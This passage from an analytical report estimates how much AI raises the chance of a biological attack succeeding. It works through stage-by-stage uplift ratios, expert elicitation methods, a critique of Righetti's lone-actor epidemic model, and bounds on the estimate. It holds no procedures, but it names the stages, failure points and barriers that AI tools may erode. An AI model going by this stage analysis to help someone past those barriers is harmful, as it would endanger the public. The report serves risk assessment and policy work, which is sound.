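Even at a stage with a physical barrier, people have to decide what they need and in what order, and what to do when something goes wrong. Olvera is generally sceptical but thinks that AI helps substantially with sourcing, which conflicts with a ratio of 1 at acquisition. In the laboratory trial, however, participants with AI chose the right materials about as often as the others, which favours a ratio of 1. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that the effect of AI depends on the attacker, because a lone actor mainly gains information and still has to carry out the work, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into practical capacity. A ratio of 1 is therefore easier to defend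 for the lone actor.

### Alternative routes through a stage

The weakest-link argument also depends on how many ways there are through the hardest stage, and Anterola and colleagues allow for several at acquisition and delivery. If $q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_m$ are the chances of success by each of $m$ independent routes, the chance of clearing the stage is

$$p_{\text{stage}} = 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_m).$$

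If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. The whole chain's maximum chance of success therefore rises from 10% to 27%, and more of the laboratory uplift carries through to the final result.

AI can also raise success at the stage by opening a new route, without making the usual one easier. Suppose there is only one workable route, with a 10% chance of success, and AI makes a second one workable, also with a 10% chance. The chance of clearing the stage rises from 10% to 19%, a ratio of 1.9. A researcher who tested people only on the original route would find a ratio of 1 and could wrongly apply it to the whole stage. Any future trial of acquisition could have this problem, because a trial has to give everyone the same task and will usually fix the route in advance.

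Extra routes can also reduce the effect of AI's help. If an attacker already has three routes, each with a 10% chance of success, and AI doubles the chance for one of them, the chance of passing the stage rises from 27% to 35%, a ratio of 1.3. With a single route, the same help would double the chance of passing. When an attacker already has many good routes, the stage provides little protection and AI has less to add.

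The formula also assumes that routes succeed or fail independently, but real ones may fail together. A problem that stops a novice on one route, such as a lack of money or a poor cover story, may stop them on the next, and a failed attempt may attract attention. In the extreme case, trying three routes gives no better chance of success than trying only the best one. Trying several also takes persistence, and Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers willing to work for a month would continue for three. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how far one route can substitute for another, and that the answer probably depends on the kind of actor. A funded team could pursue several routes at once, but for a lone novice the single-route figure may be close to the truth.

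### Whether automation and design tools are eroding the barriers

Anterola and colleagues think that the physical barriers hold today but are weakening, because AI tools are turning some practical problems into information problems and machines are taking over some of the manual work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives several of the same examples and adds others.

- CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that plans gene-editing experiments, has supported successful experiments by junior researchers.
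- BioMARS, which connects AI agents to a two-armed robot, has grown cells with results comparable to manual work.
- In three laboratory checks, instructions written by one of OpenAI's models correctly directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA.
- The Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents, designed 92 small antibody-like proteins that researchers then tested successfully in a laboratory.

Both sources report that Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. They found that current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. This is some reason to think that the necessary knowledge can be written down, but it is weaker evidence about what novices can do with the instructions. The laboratory trial deserves more weight on that question, for models of its generation, because its participants had to do the work themselves.

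Most of these examples concern design or laboratory work, often by trained people with good equipment. They make it harder to believe that AI will never help with physical tasks, but they provide little evidence about acquisition and almost none about dissemination. Anterola and colleagues cite LabOS, which combines AI agents with smart glasses and robots, as evidence about formulation and delivery, but LabOS assists laboratory work. Someone who could buy and run such equipment would already be a more capable attacker than a novice, so AI may help novices less than the demonstrations suggest.

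Sceptics can reply that none of this amounts to a complete attack. Anterola and colleagues say so themselves, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that no published study has shown AI designing a novel human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory confirmation. This is a good reply to the claim that AI has already removed the barriers, but it does little to justify a ratio of exactly 1, which would be wrong if AI raised success at a single untested stage from 20% to 24%. Requiring a demonstration of a complete attack before changing the ratio would also mean never changing it, because nobody could lawfully carry out such a demonstration.

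Anterola and colleagues call the reassurance from the weakest link a "monitored, time-limited assumption". An estimator who enters a ratio of 1 should therefore say which models and which kind of attacker it applies to, and set a date for revisiting it. The assumption is easiest to defend at dissemination, where none of these tools operates, but it would also be hardest to monitor there, because none of the indicators that Anterola and colleagues reviewed measures delivery specifically.

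## Filling the gap with expert estimates

Entering a ratio of 1 for an untested stage is already a judgement, but it does not show how uncertain the estimator is. The alternative is to ask experts on that stage what they expect and enter their answer as an elicited prior.

### The case for asking experts

Nobody has published a human uplift trial of scale-up or dissemination, but some people have worked in industrial production, studied failed plots or tested how well suppliers screen orders. They know where such work tends to go wrong and can judge whether better advice would have helped. An estimator who enters 1 for these stages ignores that knowledge. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, cites two risk researchers who call expert judgement "the main source for reducing epistemic uncertainty" about terrorism, because attacks are too rare to provide much data.

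An elicited prior can also reflect a lack of evidence better than a ratio of 1 does. An expert who doesn't know whether AI helps with dissemination can give a wide range around 1, but a ratio of exactly 1 looks the same whether the estimator is unsure or certain that AI doesn't help.

Murray and colleagues add that a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. Two experts who both expect AI to help significantly with scale-up may have ratios of 1.2 and 4 in mind, and they will only find out if somebody asks for numbers. Once they have given ranges, an estimator can see which stage contributes most of the uncertainty and direct research money to it.

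### An elicitation step by step

Most structured elicitations derive from the Delphi procedure, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others answered and then revise. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, use a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) in a method they published in December 2025. They developed the method on cyberattacks, but an estimator could apply the same steps to dissemination in the worked example.

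The estimator first specifies the actor and the stage. They could then ask experts, "Of 100 small untrained teams that have already completed every earlier stage and will keep trying for six months, how many would complete dissemination with the internet alone, and how many with the AI system as well?" An expert who answers 30 and 33 has given a baseline of 30% and an uplift ratio of 1.1. Asking for two counts is safer than asking for the ratio directly, because neither count can exceed 100 and the estimator also gets a baseline. The question specifies teams that have already completed every earlier stage because the product formula needs conditional probabilities.

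Murray and colleagues first give the experts historical rates, incident reports and similar cases, along with benchmark tasks that show how capable the AI system is. Each expert then independently gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The confidence figure matters because people mean different things by "plausible". If two experts both give a range of 25 to 45, but one is 80% confident in it and the other 50%, the less confident expert's distribution should be nearly twice as wide.

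The experts then discuss their answers, while experienced forecasters question their reasoning. In the dissemination example, they might discover that one expert assumed a single attempt and another assumed several. Each expert then revises their numbers, and only the revised numbers are used.

To pool the answers, the researchers turn each expert's numbers into a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times and records each result. Each draw takes the values for all stages from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose one expert gives a ratio of 1 at each of the three untested stages and another gives 1.8. Using one expert per draw gives a combined ratio of either 1 or 5.8, averaging 3.4. Choosing an expert separately for each stage would lower the average to 2.7, because most draws would mix the two views. Keeping each expert's answers together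 is better if the experts disagree about AI in general, because someone who is optimistic about one stage will probably be optimistic about the next.

Murray and colleagues report that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of expertise. To save effort, they don't ask about uplift at steps with a baseline above 85%, where AI has little room to help.

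When Murray and colleagues tried the procedure with nine cybersecurity experts, the experts differed greatly in how sure they were of their own ranges. They also disagreed more about uplift when the hypothetical AI system could do harder tasks. These differences will probably be larger for biological attacks, because the experts will have less data on past attacks.

The researchers also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but with less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. This makes them a doubtful substitute for human experts at an untested stage, where much of what the estimator wants to learn is how wide the distribution is.

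Murray and colleagues believe that their method would work for biological weapons but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They also warn that few people may know both biology and AI well. SaferAI has also taken part in an elicitation for the EU with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, but no results appear to be public yet.

### Righetti's estimate of operational success

The most detailed public attempt to put numbers on the untested stages of a biological attack is Righetti's model of lone actors who try to start an epidemic. It multiplies six quantities:

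$$A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D .$$

$A$ is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, $L$ is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and $O$ is the share of those who would also succeed operationally. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year, $E$ is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does.

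Righetti includes operational success because laboratory trials leave it out. Someone who can make a virus in a trial, where the organisers provide the materials and nobody is trying to stop them, might still fail in the real world. He has no direct data on how often this happens, so he estimates it in several ways.

Righetti first builds a small model of four operational steps. An established technique for predicting human error assigns a failure rate of about 30% to new and complex tasks, so the chance of completing all four steps is 0.7⁴, or about 25%. Righetti calls this calculation naive, and the result depends heavily on how he divides the work. In an appendix he groups the operational challenges into three, which would give 34%. For complex laboratory tasks, he takes an error rate of 16% from the same technique, and four steps at that rate would give a 50% chance of success.

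He also looks at how often other difficult or criminal projects succeed.

| Evidence | Success rate | Use in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lone actors seeking biological weapons, 10 of 48 | 21% | Direct comparison |
| All attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, 263 of 581 | 45% | Background to the comparison above |
| Twentieth-century terrorists interested in biological weapons, 8 of 14 | 57% | Upper bound |
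| High-value heists, 18 of 23 | 78% | Upper bound |
| Terrorist attacks that killed anyone, in the US and Europe | 11% and 25% | Lower bound |
| Post-war plots against US presidents that injured the target, 2 of 32 | 6% | Lower bound |
| Survey question on one acquisition task | 1% to 10% | Lower bound |

Righetti points out many of the weaknesses himself. For example, databases of plots probably miss failures, and the people who carried out the heists had better resources than a lone attacker. The direct comparison may also be flawed because some of the 38 lone actors who failed to obtain a biological weapon may have failed at the laboratory work. He already counts that barrier under $L$, so using their overall failure rate for $O$ would count it twice and make operational success look too rare.

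The figures in the table range from 1% to 78%, so choosing an estimate takes a great deal of judgement. Righetti settles on about 20% for novices in general, with a range of 10% to 60%. He then raises this estimate because the model uses the rate among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, who are probably more capable or more persistent than average. He makes this adjustment without a formula, and notes that it would be unnecessary if laboratory success were mostly luck.

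Righetti then considers a hypothetical AI system that raises the share of science graduates who succeed in the laboratory from 1% to 11% and also helps people write satisfactory operational plans. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. His 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without the system and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% without the system and 0.6% with it. The web page for Righetti's report gives these medians as his own conclusion, so people may quote either pair of estimates as his result.

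Neither pair measures end-to-end uplift as this report defines it, because both also depend on how many people try. Righetti assumes that a more helpful AI system would double the share of graduates and other novices who make an attempt. Without that assumption, his central values give an annual chance of about 0.7% with the AI system, rather than 1.1%.

### Two oddities in the summary table

In his summary tables, Righetti labels the operational figures as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", which would make them failure rates. In the body of the report, he treats nearly identical figures as success rates. The tables also give the same figures with and without AI, even though the scenario's AI system is supposed to help with operations.

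Multiplying the other values in the summary table shows which label is right. The calculation below uses 67% for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 26% for everyone else.

| Reading of the operational figures | Annual chance without AI | Annual chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Failure rates | 0.18% | 2.7% |
| Published result | 0.15% | 1.05% |

The calculation comes close to the published result only if the figures are success rates, so the summary tables almost certainly mislabel them as failure rates. If they were failure rates, novices would also be better at operations than people with doctorates, which contradicts Righetti's argument that experts can more easily give a legitimate reason for their activities.

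Righetti writes that he raised the novice figure from about 20% to 50%, but his table gives 26%. Appendix 2.5, which discusses how hard the operational steps are, doesn't explain the difference. Using 50% for graduates and other novices would put the annual chance at 0.20% without AI and 2.0% with it. The figure with AI would be nearly double his published estimate.

Righetti deliberately uses the same figures with and without AI because he assumes that AI's operational help offsets the lower ability of the extra people who reach this stage. Based on his other numbers, if these people were no better than the average novice, their operational success rate without AI's help would be about 20%. AI would have to multiply that rate by 1.3 to match the 26% in his table, or by 2.5 to match the 50% in his text. The extra people would probably be somewhat better than average, so the necessary factor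 would be smaller in either case.

This matters more for an end-to-end ratio than the choice between 26% and 50% does. Within each group of actors, the baseline for operational success cancels out of the ratio. Most of Righetti's evidence is about that baseline. AI's effect on operations doesn't cancel, and he bases his estimate of it on one assumption in a footnote. His work is therefore more useful for estimating absolute risk than for filling in the missing uplift ratios. One of his reviewers doubted that operational success was a useful quantity to estimate, and he records that four others raised the point.

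### Asking about the whole risk

Experts can also estimate the overall risk without dividing an attack into stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming AI had reached a particular capability. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year without conditions, and rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

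These figures are similar to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%, but neither set confirms the other because they estimate different risks. A human-caused epidemic could come from a state, an organised group or possibly an accident, while Righetti considers only lone actors and very small groups. He also counts any epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths.

Asking experts to estimate the whole risk at once lets them allow for routes and stages that a list of steps would miss, but nobody can tell from their estimates what they assumed about a particular stage.

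In answer to another question in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%, about four times the baseline, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. Righetti used answers from the same survey to estimate that about 1% of science graduates could do this today, so a rise to half would be much larger than the fourfold rise in risk. The experts may have believed that acquisition and dissemination would still stop most novices, or that most of the risk comes from states and skilled groups, which would gain little. The 1.25% is compatible with both beliefs, which imply very different ratios at the untested stages.

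The experts' estimates of the effect of safeguards have the same problem. Their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed that AI companies protected their models against misuse and that the law required synthetic DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Screening acts on acquisition, so the experts evidently did not think the later stages were enough protection by themselves. But the question combined the two measures, so the answer doesn't show how much of the fall was due to screening.

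A stage-by-stage estimate is also easier to update. If someone ran a trial of acquisition, an estimator could replace the experts' ratio for that stage and keep the others, while a whole-risk estimate would require a new survey. An estimator with the resources could ask experts for both kinds of estimate and investigate any large gap between them. Righetti did something similar. His reviewers estimated each part of the model, saw the overall result and could then give a different figure. Several did, though he found that the model approximated their final judgements well.

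### Biases in elicited estimates

**Anchoring** is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Righetti's reviewers had read his draft before they gave their own estimates, and he acknowledges that he accepted some anchoring in return for better-informed answers. Their agreement with him is therefore weak evidence that he is right. In the worked example, an expert who knows that the laboratory trial found a ratio of 2 might start from 2 at dissemination as well, even though the work is quite different. The resulting estimates can be too high or too low, depending on what the organiser showed first. Asking for private estimates before any discussion, as IDEA requires, limits the influence of the other experts but not that of the briefing material.

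**Shared sources.** Experts on biological attacks have read the same few case studies and trials, so they may make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ experts have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of nine is worth 1.8 independent experts and a panel of 46 is worth just under 2. Beyond a small panel, an estimator gains more from finding people with different experience than from adding more people with the same background.

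Separate studies can overlap too. Righetti used the answers of the 46 experts and 22 forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute survey as evidence for his model. The institute also recommended his five superforecasters based on their answers in that survey. The two studies are therefore much less independent than they appear.

Some experts also have evidence that the others lack. For example, some who gave high answers to Righetti's acquisition question cited private tests. If those tests were sound, taking the median discarded the best information in the survey. Discussion is supposed to prevent this, but it can't when the people who know most are unable to share the details.

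**Double counting.** An expert estimating AI's help with scale-up may include its help with laboratory problems, which the trial has already measured. If the expert's answer is 1.5 and laboratory help accounts for a factor of 1.2, the correct ratio for scale-up is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, and using 1.5 would make the end-to-end estimate too high by a factor of 1.2. Multiplying a whole-risk ratio by the result of a laboratory trial would be a larger mistake of the same kind, because the whole-risk ratio already includes AI's help in the laboratory.

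Experts can also count the same obstacle twice, which makes the baseline too low. For example, setting up a working laboratory could belong to acquisition or to laboratory production, and experts may lower their estimates for it at both stages. Murray and colleagues try to prevent this by leaving out any step whose ways of failing overlap with those of an earlier step. Listing what the attacker has already achieved in the question can also prevent much of this double counting.

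### Medians and means

Researchers usually report a panel's median because a few extreme answers can't move it far. But those answers may matter a great deal to a risk estimate.

Suppose that a panel's median ratios in the worked example are 1.2 for acquisition, 1.5 for scale-up and 1.1 for dissemination. With the measured ratio of 2 for laboratory production, the end-to-end ratio is

$$2 \times 1.2 \times 1.5 \times 1.1 = 3.96,$$

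or about 4. The chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 0.15% to 0.59%. That is already twice the estimate from assuming no help at the untested stages, and it still understates the average.

A ratio can't fall below zero but can rise well above 1, so its distribution usually has a longer tail on the high side. Analysts often represent this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal curve. If the natural logarithm of each untested ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5, the panel puts a 90% chance on the true ratio lying between 0.44 and 2.3 times the median, which is fairly modest uncertainty for something nobody has measured.

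For a lognormal quantity, the mean is the median multiplied by $e^{s^2/2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If the errors at the three stages are independent, their variances add, so $s^2 = 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and the mean of the product is 1.46 times the product of the medians. If the errors are fully dependent, so that an expert who underestimates one stage underestimates the others by the same factor, the standard deviations add instead, so $s = 3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ and the mean is 3.1 times the product of the medians.

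These multipliers are too high for the worked example because they allow some probabilities to exceed 100%. The baselines limit the multiplier to 2 for acquisition, 5 for scale-up and 3.3 for dissemination. The table shows the effect of capping each stage at 100%.

| Errors at the three stages | Mean ratio before capping | Mean ratio after capping | Average chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
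| Independent | 5.8 | 5.3 | 0.79% |
| Fully dependent | 12.2 | 8.9 | 1.33% |

The experts' medians are the same in both rows, so anyone who reports a ratio of 4 when the errors are strongly dependent understates the average by more than half. Some dependence is likely, since the main unknown at every stage may be how good AI's practical advice is. The median describes the middle of the panel's uncertainty, so estimating the expected number of successful attacks requires the mean.

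The same arithmetic weakens the assumption that AI gives no help at the untested stages. If a panel's median ratio were 1 at all three stages, with the same uncertainty, the average combined ratio before capping would still be between 1.46 and 3.1. Experts who think AI is as likely to hinder as to help can therefore expect it to raise the chance of success on average.

The difference between means and medians seems to affect Righetti's published figures. He estimates a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people on average, which implies 3,750 expected deaths a year. His headline figure for the same scenario is 2,000, which he elsewhere describes as the median of his simulations. His 90% range is 146 to 35,000 deaths, and if the distribution is roughly lognormal, the mean would be about 9,000. The same difference may also explain why his operational success rate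 for novices is 26% in some tables and 33% in another. A lognormal distribution with his 90% range of 10% to 70% has a median of 26% and a mean of about 32%.

Dividing one median by another can also be misleading. Suppose three experts put the annual risk without AI at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%. With AI, the first expert raises their estimate to 1.5% and the other two keep theirs the same. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, although two of the three experts expect no increase. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the same two medians, and we can't tell from them how many experts expected a fivefold rise. An estimator should therefore calculate each expert's ratio before pooling the ratios.

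The mean also has a weakness, because it depends on the highest values that experts consider possible, which are the ones they know least about. Asking for more extreme percentiles would produce a more detailed estimate of these values, but the experts would not know any more about them. Murray and colleagues warn that their three-value questions probably underestimate total risk when very large outcomes are possible, and recommend modelling such outcomes separately.

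### How far to trust the experts

Nobody estimating the risk of biological attacks gets the regular feedback that weather forecasters learn from. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that when two methods agree but there are no outcomes to check them against, they may both be wrong. They checked their cyber model once by secretly changing three of the twelve baseline probabilities that an expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging for cyberattacks, where an expert can compare estimates with many real incidents, but a specialist in dissemination would have far less to compare them with.

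The closest thing to a check on expert estimates in biology is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. They had planned for much higher completion rates than they found, and had assumed that AI would more than double those rates. These were assumptions for choosing the size of the trial, not results of a structured elicitation. Even so, well-informed people greatly overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help them, at the stage that researchers understand best.

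A defender of elicitation can answer that the lack of attack outcomes is just as much a problem for someone who enters a ratio of 1. Elicitation at least allows some indirect testing. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions about uplift studies before the results come in. An estimator could likewise ask experts to forecast the next laboratory trial, then give more weight at the untested stages to those who forecast well. That would reward good judgement about AI and novices, though not necessarily knowledge of scale-up or dissemination.

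Experts have also been wrong about the speed of AI progress. Most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the AI capabilities covered by the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Yet by April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

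The usual reply is that predicting when AI will pass a test is different from predicting what would happen if it did. A biologist may know little about AI progress and still judge correctly how much a given level of AI help would matter. On this view, the mistake about dates does not undermine the 1.5% forecast, and the forecast became more relevant when o3 passed the test.

That reply is only partly convincing. An expert who expected no AI to pass the test until the 2030s may have imagined that any system able to pass it would be far more capable in other ways. When a model passed in 2025, the same expert might have decided that the test was easier than they had thought, and lowered the 1.5% estimate. Conditional estimates therefore need repeating once the condition has come true. Experts also underestimated AI's progress on the test, while the laboratory trial's planners overestimated how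 much AI would help novices, so an estimator can't correct both errors by moving every expert's number in the same direction.

An older criticism applies to any method that multiplies expert probabilities along a chain. In 2008 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, which worked in roughly this way, and advised against relying on it until the department corrected its faults. One of the main objections was that the assessment gave attackers' decisions fixed probabilities, as if they were equipment failures, but attackers can watch how defences change and choose a different plan.

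The committee recommended continuing to elicit expert judgements, but within models that treat attackers as intelligent opponents. Righetti follows some of the advice from the wider debate about such assessments by keeping his model simple, setting out the arguments behind each number and letting readers change the inputs. He also assumes that more people will attempt an attack when AI makes success more likely, which is a crude way of modelling how attackers respond to circumstances.

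The objection still applies to a single untested stage. If experts estimate the chance of success at acquisition by one route, their estimate will be out of date as soon as a new rule closes that route and attackers turn to another. A better question is how likely the attacker is to succeed by whichever available route suits them best, under a specified set of rules. The estimator has to ask again when the rules change, as they would when a more capable model appears.

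## Bounding the estimate with best and worst cases

An estimator can use expert estimates for an untested stage, but nobody can check whether the experts' distribution is right. Murray and colleagues, who elicited such estimates for cyberattacks, advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. An estimator can instead work out how low and how high the end-to-end ratio could be under stated assumptions, which doesn't require a distribution.

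The range follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, so anyone who rejects it has to say which assumption is wrong. A range also shows how little is known about a stage, which an average would hide. If the best and worst cases lead to the same decision, that decision doesn't require a more precise estimate.

### Computing the extremes

The end-to-end ratio is the product of the stage ratios. Because no stage ratio can be negative, raising one while holding the others fixed never lowers the product. Setting every stage to its highest ratio therefore gives the upper bound, and setting every stage to its lowest gives the lower bound, so two calculations are enough however many stages are untested.

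Because success can't exceed 100%, a stage with baseline $b_i$ has a ratio of at most $1/b_i$, which in the worked example is 2 at acquisition, 5 at scale-up and 3.3 at dissemination. With the measured ratio of 2 for laboratory production, the two extremes are

$$2 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times 2 \times 5 \times 3.33 \approx 67.$$

The chance that an attempt succeeds lies between 0.3% and 10%. The lower value is the zero-uplift estimate, which is a true bound only if AI does not reduce the attacker's combined chances at the untested stages.

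That 10% is the success rate at laboratory production with AI. If everyone obtained the materials, and everyone who succeeded in the laboratory also completed the later stages, the whole chain would succeed as often as the laboratory work. The upper limit on the chance of success therefore comes from the trial and requires no guess about the untested stages.

The upper ratio depends on guesses because it divides 10% by the end-to-end baseline. If the baseline for dissemination were 3% instead of 30%, the upper ratio would rise from 67 to 667, while the upper chance of success would stay at 10%. If the estimator had instead overlooked a second, independent route through acquisition that also works half the time, the acquisition baseline would be 75% and the upper ratio would fall to 44. An analyst who thinks attackers have almost no chance without AI will get a more alarming ratio than one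 who thinks they are fairly capable, so the chance of success is the safer figure to report for the worst case.

Both extremes also treat the laboratory ratio of 2 as exact. If it were as uncertain as Hong and colleagues' result, which had a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, the range would run from 0.24 to 87. Even that range would not be a strict bound, since the true value can lie outside a confidence interval.

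Bounds can also help when an estimator has success rates from separate groups of people and doesn't know how they are related. OpenAI's 2024 study left this problem by giving participants unconnected tasks. If $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ are the shares of one population that could clear each stage, the share that could clear all of them satisfies

$$\max\bigl(0,\; p_1 + \cdots + p_n - (n-1)\bigr) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(p_1, \ldots, p_n).$$

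Mathematicians call these best and worst cases the Fréchet bounds. If 50% of teams pass each of two stages, the share that passes both could range from zero, if every team that passes one stage fails the other, to 50%, if the same teams pass both. The 34% for the earlier mixture of skilled and unskilled teams is inside this range.

### Narrowing the range

A ratio that could be anywhere from 2 to 67 is too vague for most purposes. Such wide ranges are common for rare catastrophes. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that risk estimates for these events may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. An estimator can narrow the range by making more assumptions.

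| Assumption about the untested stages | Upper ratio | Upper chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from the baselines | 67 | 10% |
| AI at most doubles success at dissemination | 40 | 6% |
| AI at most doubles success at scale-up | 27 | 4% |
| AI at most doubles success at every stage | 16 | 2.4% |
| AI raises success at every stage by at most half | 6.8 | 1.0% |

The calculation provides no evidence for these assumptions, so each needs its own. The study of novices solving biology problems on a computer found a ratio above 4, so AI's effect can exceed the assumed limit of 2. The limit makes no difference at the acquisition stage, where the baseline success rate is 50% and can at most double.

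Evidence about why people fail would be a better basis for the upper bound. If specialists could show that 40% of scale-up attempts would fail for lack of money or equipment, whatever advice the attacker received, success at that stage could not exceed 60%. The stage's ratio would then be at most 3, and the upper end-to-end ratio would fall from 67 to 40. Specialists may find it easier to defend a claim about failures that advice can't prevent than a direct guess at AI's uplift.

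People also tend to reduce a range to its middle without noticing. The midpoint of 2 and 67 is about 34, while the geometric mean, which suits ratios better, is about 12. Choosing either one amounts to inventing a distribution, which the range was meant to avoid.

### A published test from cybersecurity

Anterola and colleagues varied two uncertain stages in this way in a model of cyberattacks. They wanted to estimate the chance that an intruder could take over an organisation's whole network, but the stage probabilities they had came from a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. They multiplied these to get a success probability of about 0.084.

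The mismatch mattered most at two stages, moving between machines inside the network and copying data out of it. These appeared to be the hardest parts of a takeover, whereas the ransomware model had found the most AI uplift at other stages. Anterola and colleagues therefore varied the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.80 for moving between machines and from 0.70 to 0.95 for copying data out, and held the other stages fixed. The overall chance of success ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12.

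That range is much narrower than the one in the worked example, mainly because both stages were already likely to succeed. Setting both to 100% would raise the result only to about 0.15. The researchers also chose the ends of the two ranges, so the test shows how sensitive the result is to those choices and does not give a strict bound. They treat the 0.084 as a placeholder and leave it out of their main estimate of harm.

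In a second test in the same paper, Anterola and colleagues check whether their conclusion holds if AI also helps defenders. Their main estimate, which ignores such help, is that public access to a highly capable model would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. Nearly three-quarters of this comes from common attacks such as phishing. If defensive AI prevented half of the harm from common attacks, the total would fall to about $43 billion, and if it prevented all of it, to about $18 billion. Both totals are above the $1 billion reference borrowed from a California law, so the conclusion that public access exceeds it still holds.

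The verdict on public access also holds under a harsher test. The estimate scales with global cybercrime losses, which could be as low as $100 billion rather than $500 billion. Even with that lower figure and complete prevention of the common attacks, the estimate is still about $3.7 billion. The verdict on access restricted to vetted users is less secure because it changes within the range of plausible losses. Both tests still rely on the researchers' own estimates of attack volumes and success rates, and extreme values for those could change the verdict on public access as well.

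### How caution compounds

Certain success at every untested stage is hard to believe, so an estimator may prefer a less extreme worst case. A common choice is the 95th percentile of each stage's elicited distribution, a value that the experts think has only a 5% chance of being too low. The product of those values is much more cautious than it looks. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes why this happens in risk models generally, where multiplying upper percentiles of independent quantities gives a still higher percentile of the product.

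The size of the effect is easy to work out for lognormal ratios. As *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015) explains, taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal. Suppose that three ratios are independent and that the logarithm of each has standard deviation $s$. The 95th percentile of each lies $1.645s$ above its median on the logarithmic scale, so the three together lie $3 \times 1.645s$ above. But the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{3}\,s$, because high values at one stage partly cancel low values at another. The distance in standard deviations is

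$$\frac{3 \times 1.645\,s}{\sqrt{3}\,s} = 1.645\sqrt{3} \approx 2.85,$$

which corresponds to about the 99.8th percentile. An estimator who meant to accept a 1-in-20 chance of being too low has accepted a chance of about 1 in 450.

Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, measures the excess by the percentile the estimate reaches and by how far it exceeds the intended figure. With $s = 0.5$, as in the earlier example of expert estimates, the 95th percentiles of the three ratios multiply to 11.8 times the product of their medians. The 95th percentile of the product is 4.2 times the product of the medians, so the cautious estimate is 2.8 times the intended figure. To reach the 95th percentile of the product, the estimator should have set each ratio at about its 83rd percentile.

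Dividing an attack into more stages makes the worst case more extreme, even if the analyst doesn't intend it. If six untested stages were each set at their 95th percentile, the product would be at about its 99.997th percentile.

Cullen found that caution compounds dramatically in some models and much less in others. It compounds less when one stage is far more uncertain than the rest, because errors in the other stages are too small to offset much of its error. With standard deviations of 1.5, 0.1 and 0.1, multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives only about the 97th percentile of the product. Dependence between the stages also weakens the effect. If the errors are fully dependent, all three ratios reach their 95th percentiles together, and so does the product. The stages of a biological attack are probably somewhat dependent, so 99.8 is likely too high for them, but multiplying their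 95th percentiles still overstates the 95th percentile of the product.

### Working back from a decision

An estimator can also run a break-even analysis, which starts with the end-to-end ratio that would change a decision and works out how much the untested stages would have to contribute to reach it. If a fivefold ratio would lead a company to add safeguards, the untested stages in the worked example would together have to contribute a factor of 5 / 2 = 2.5. If the three stages contributed equally, each would need a ratio of about 1.36, since 1.36³ is about 2.5.

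| Target end-to-end ratio | Joint ratio needed | Ratio needed at each stage | Acquisition (from 50%) | Scale-up (from 20%) | Dissemination (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.14 | 57% | 23% | 34% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.36 | 68% | 27% | 41% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.71 | 85% | 34% | 51% |

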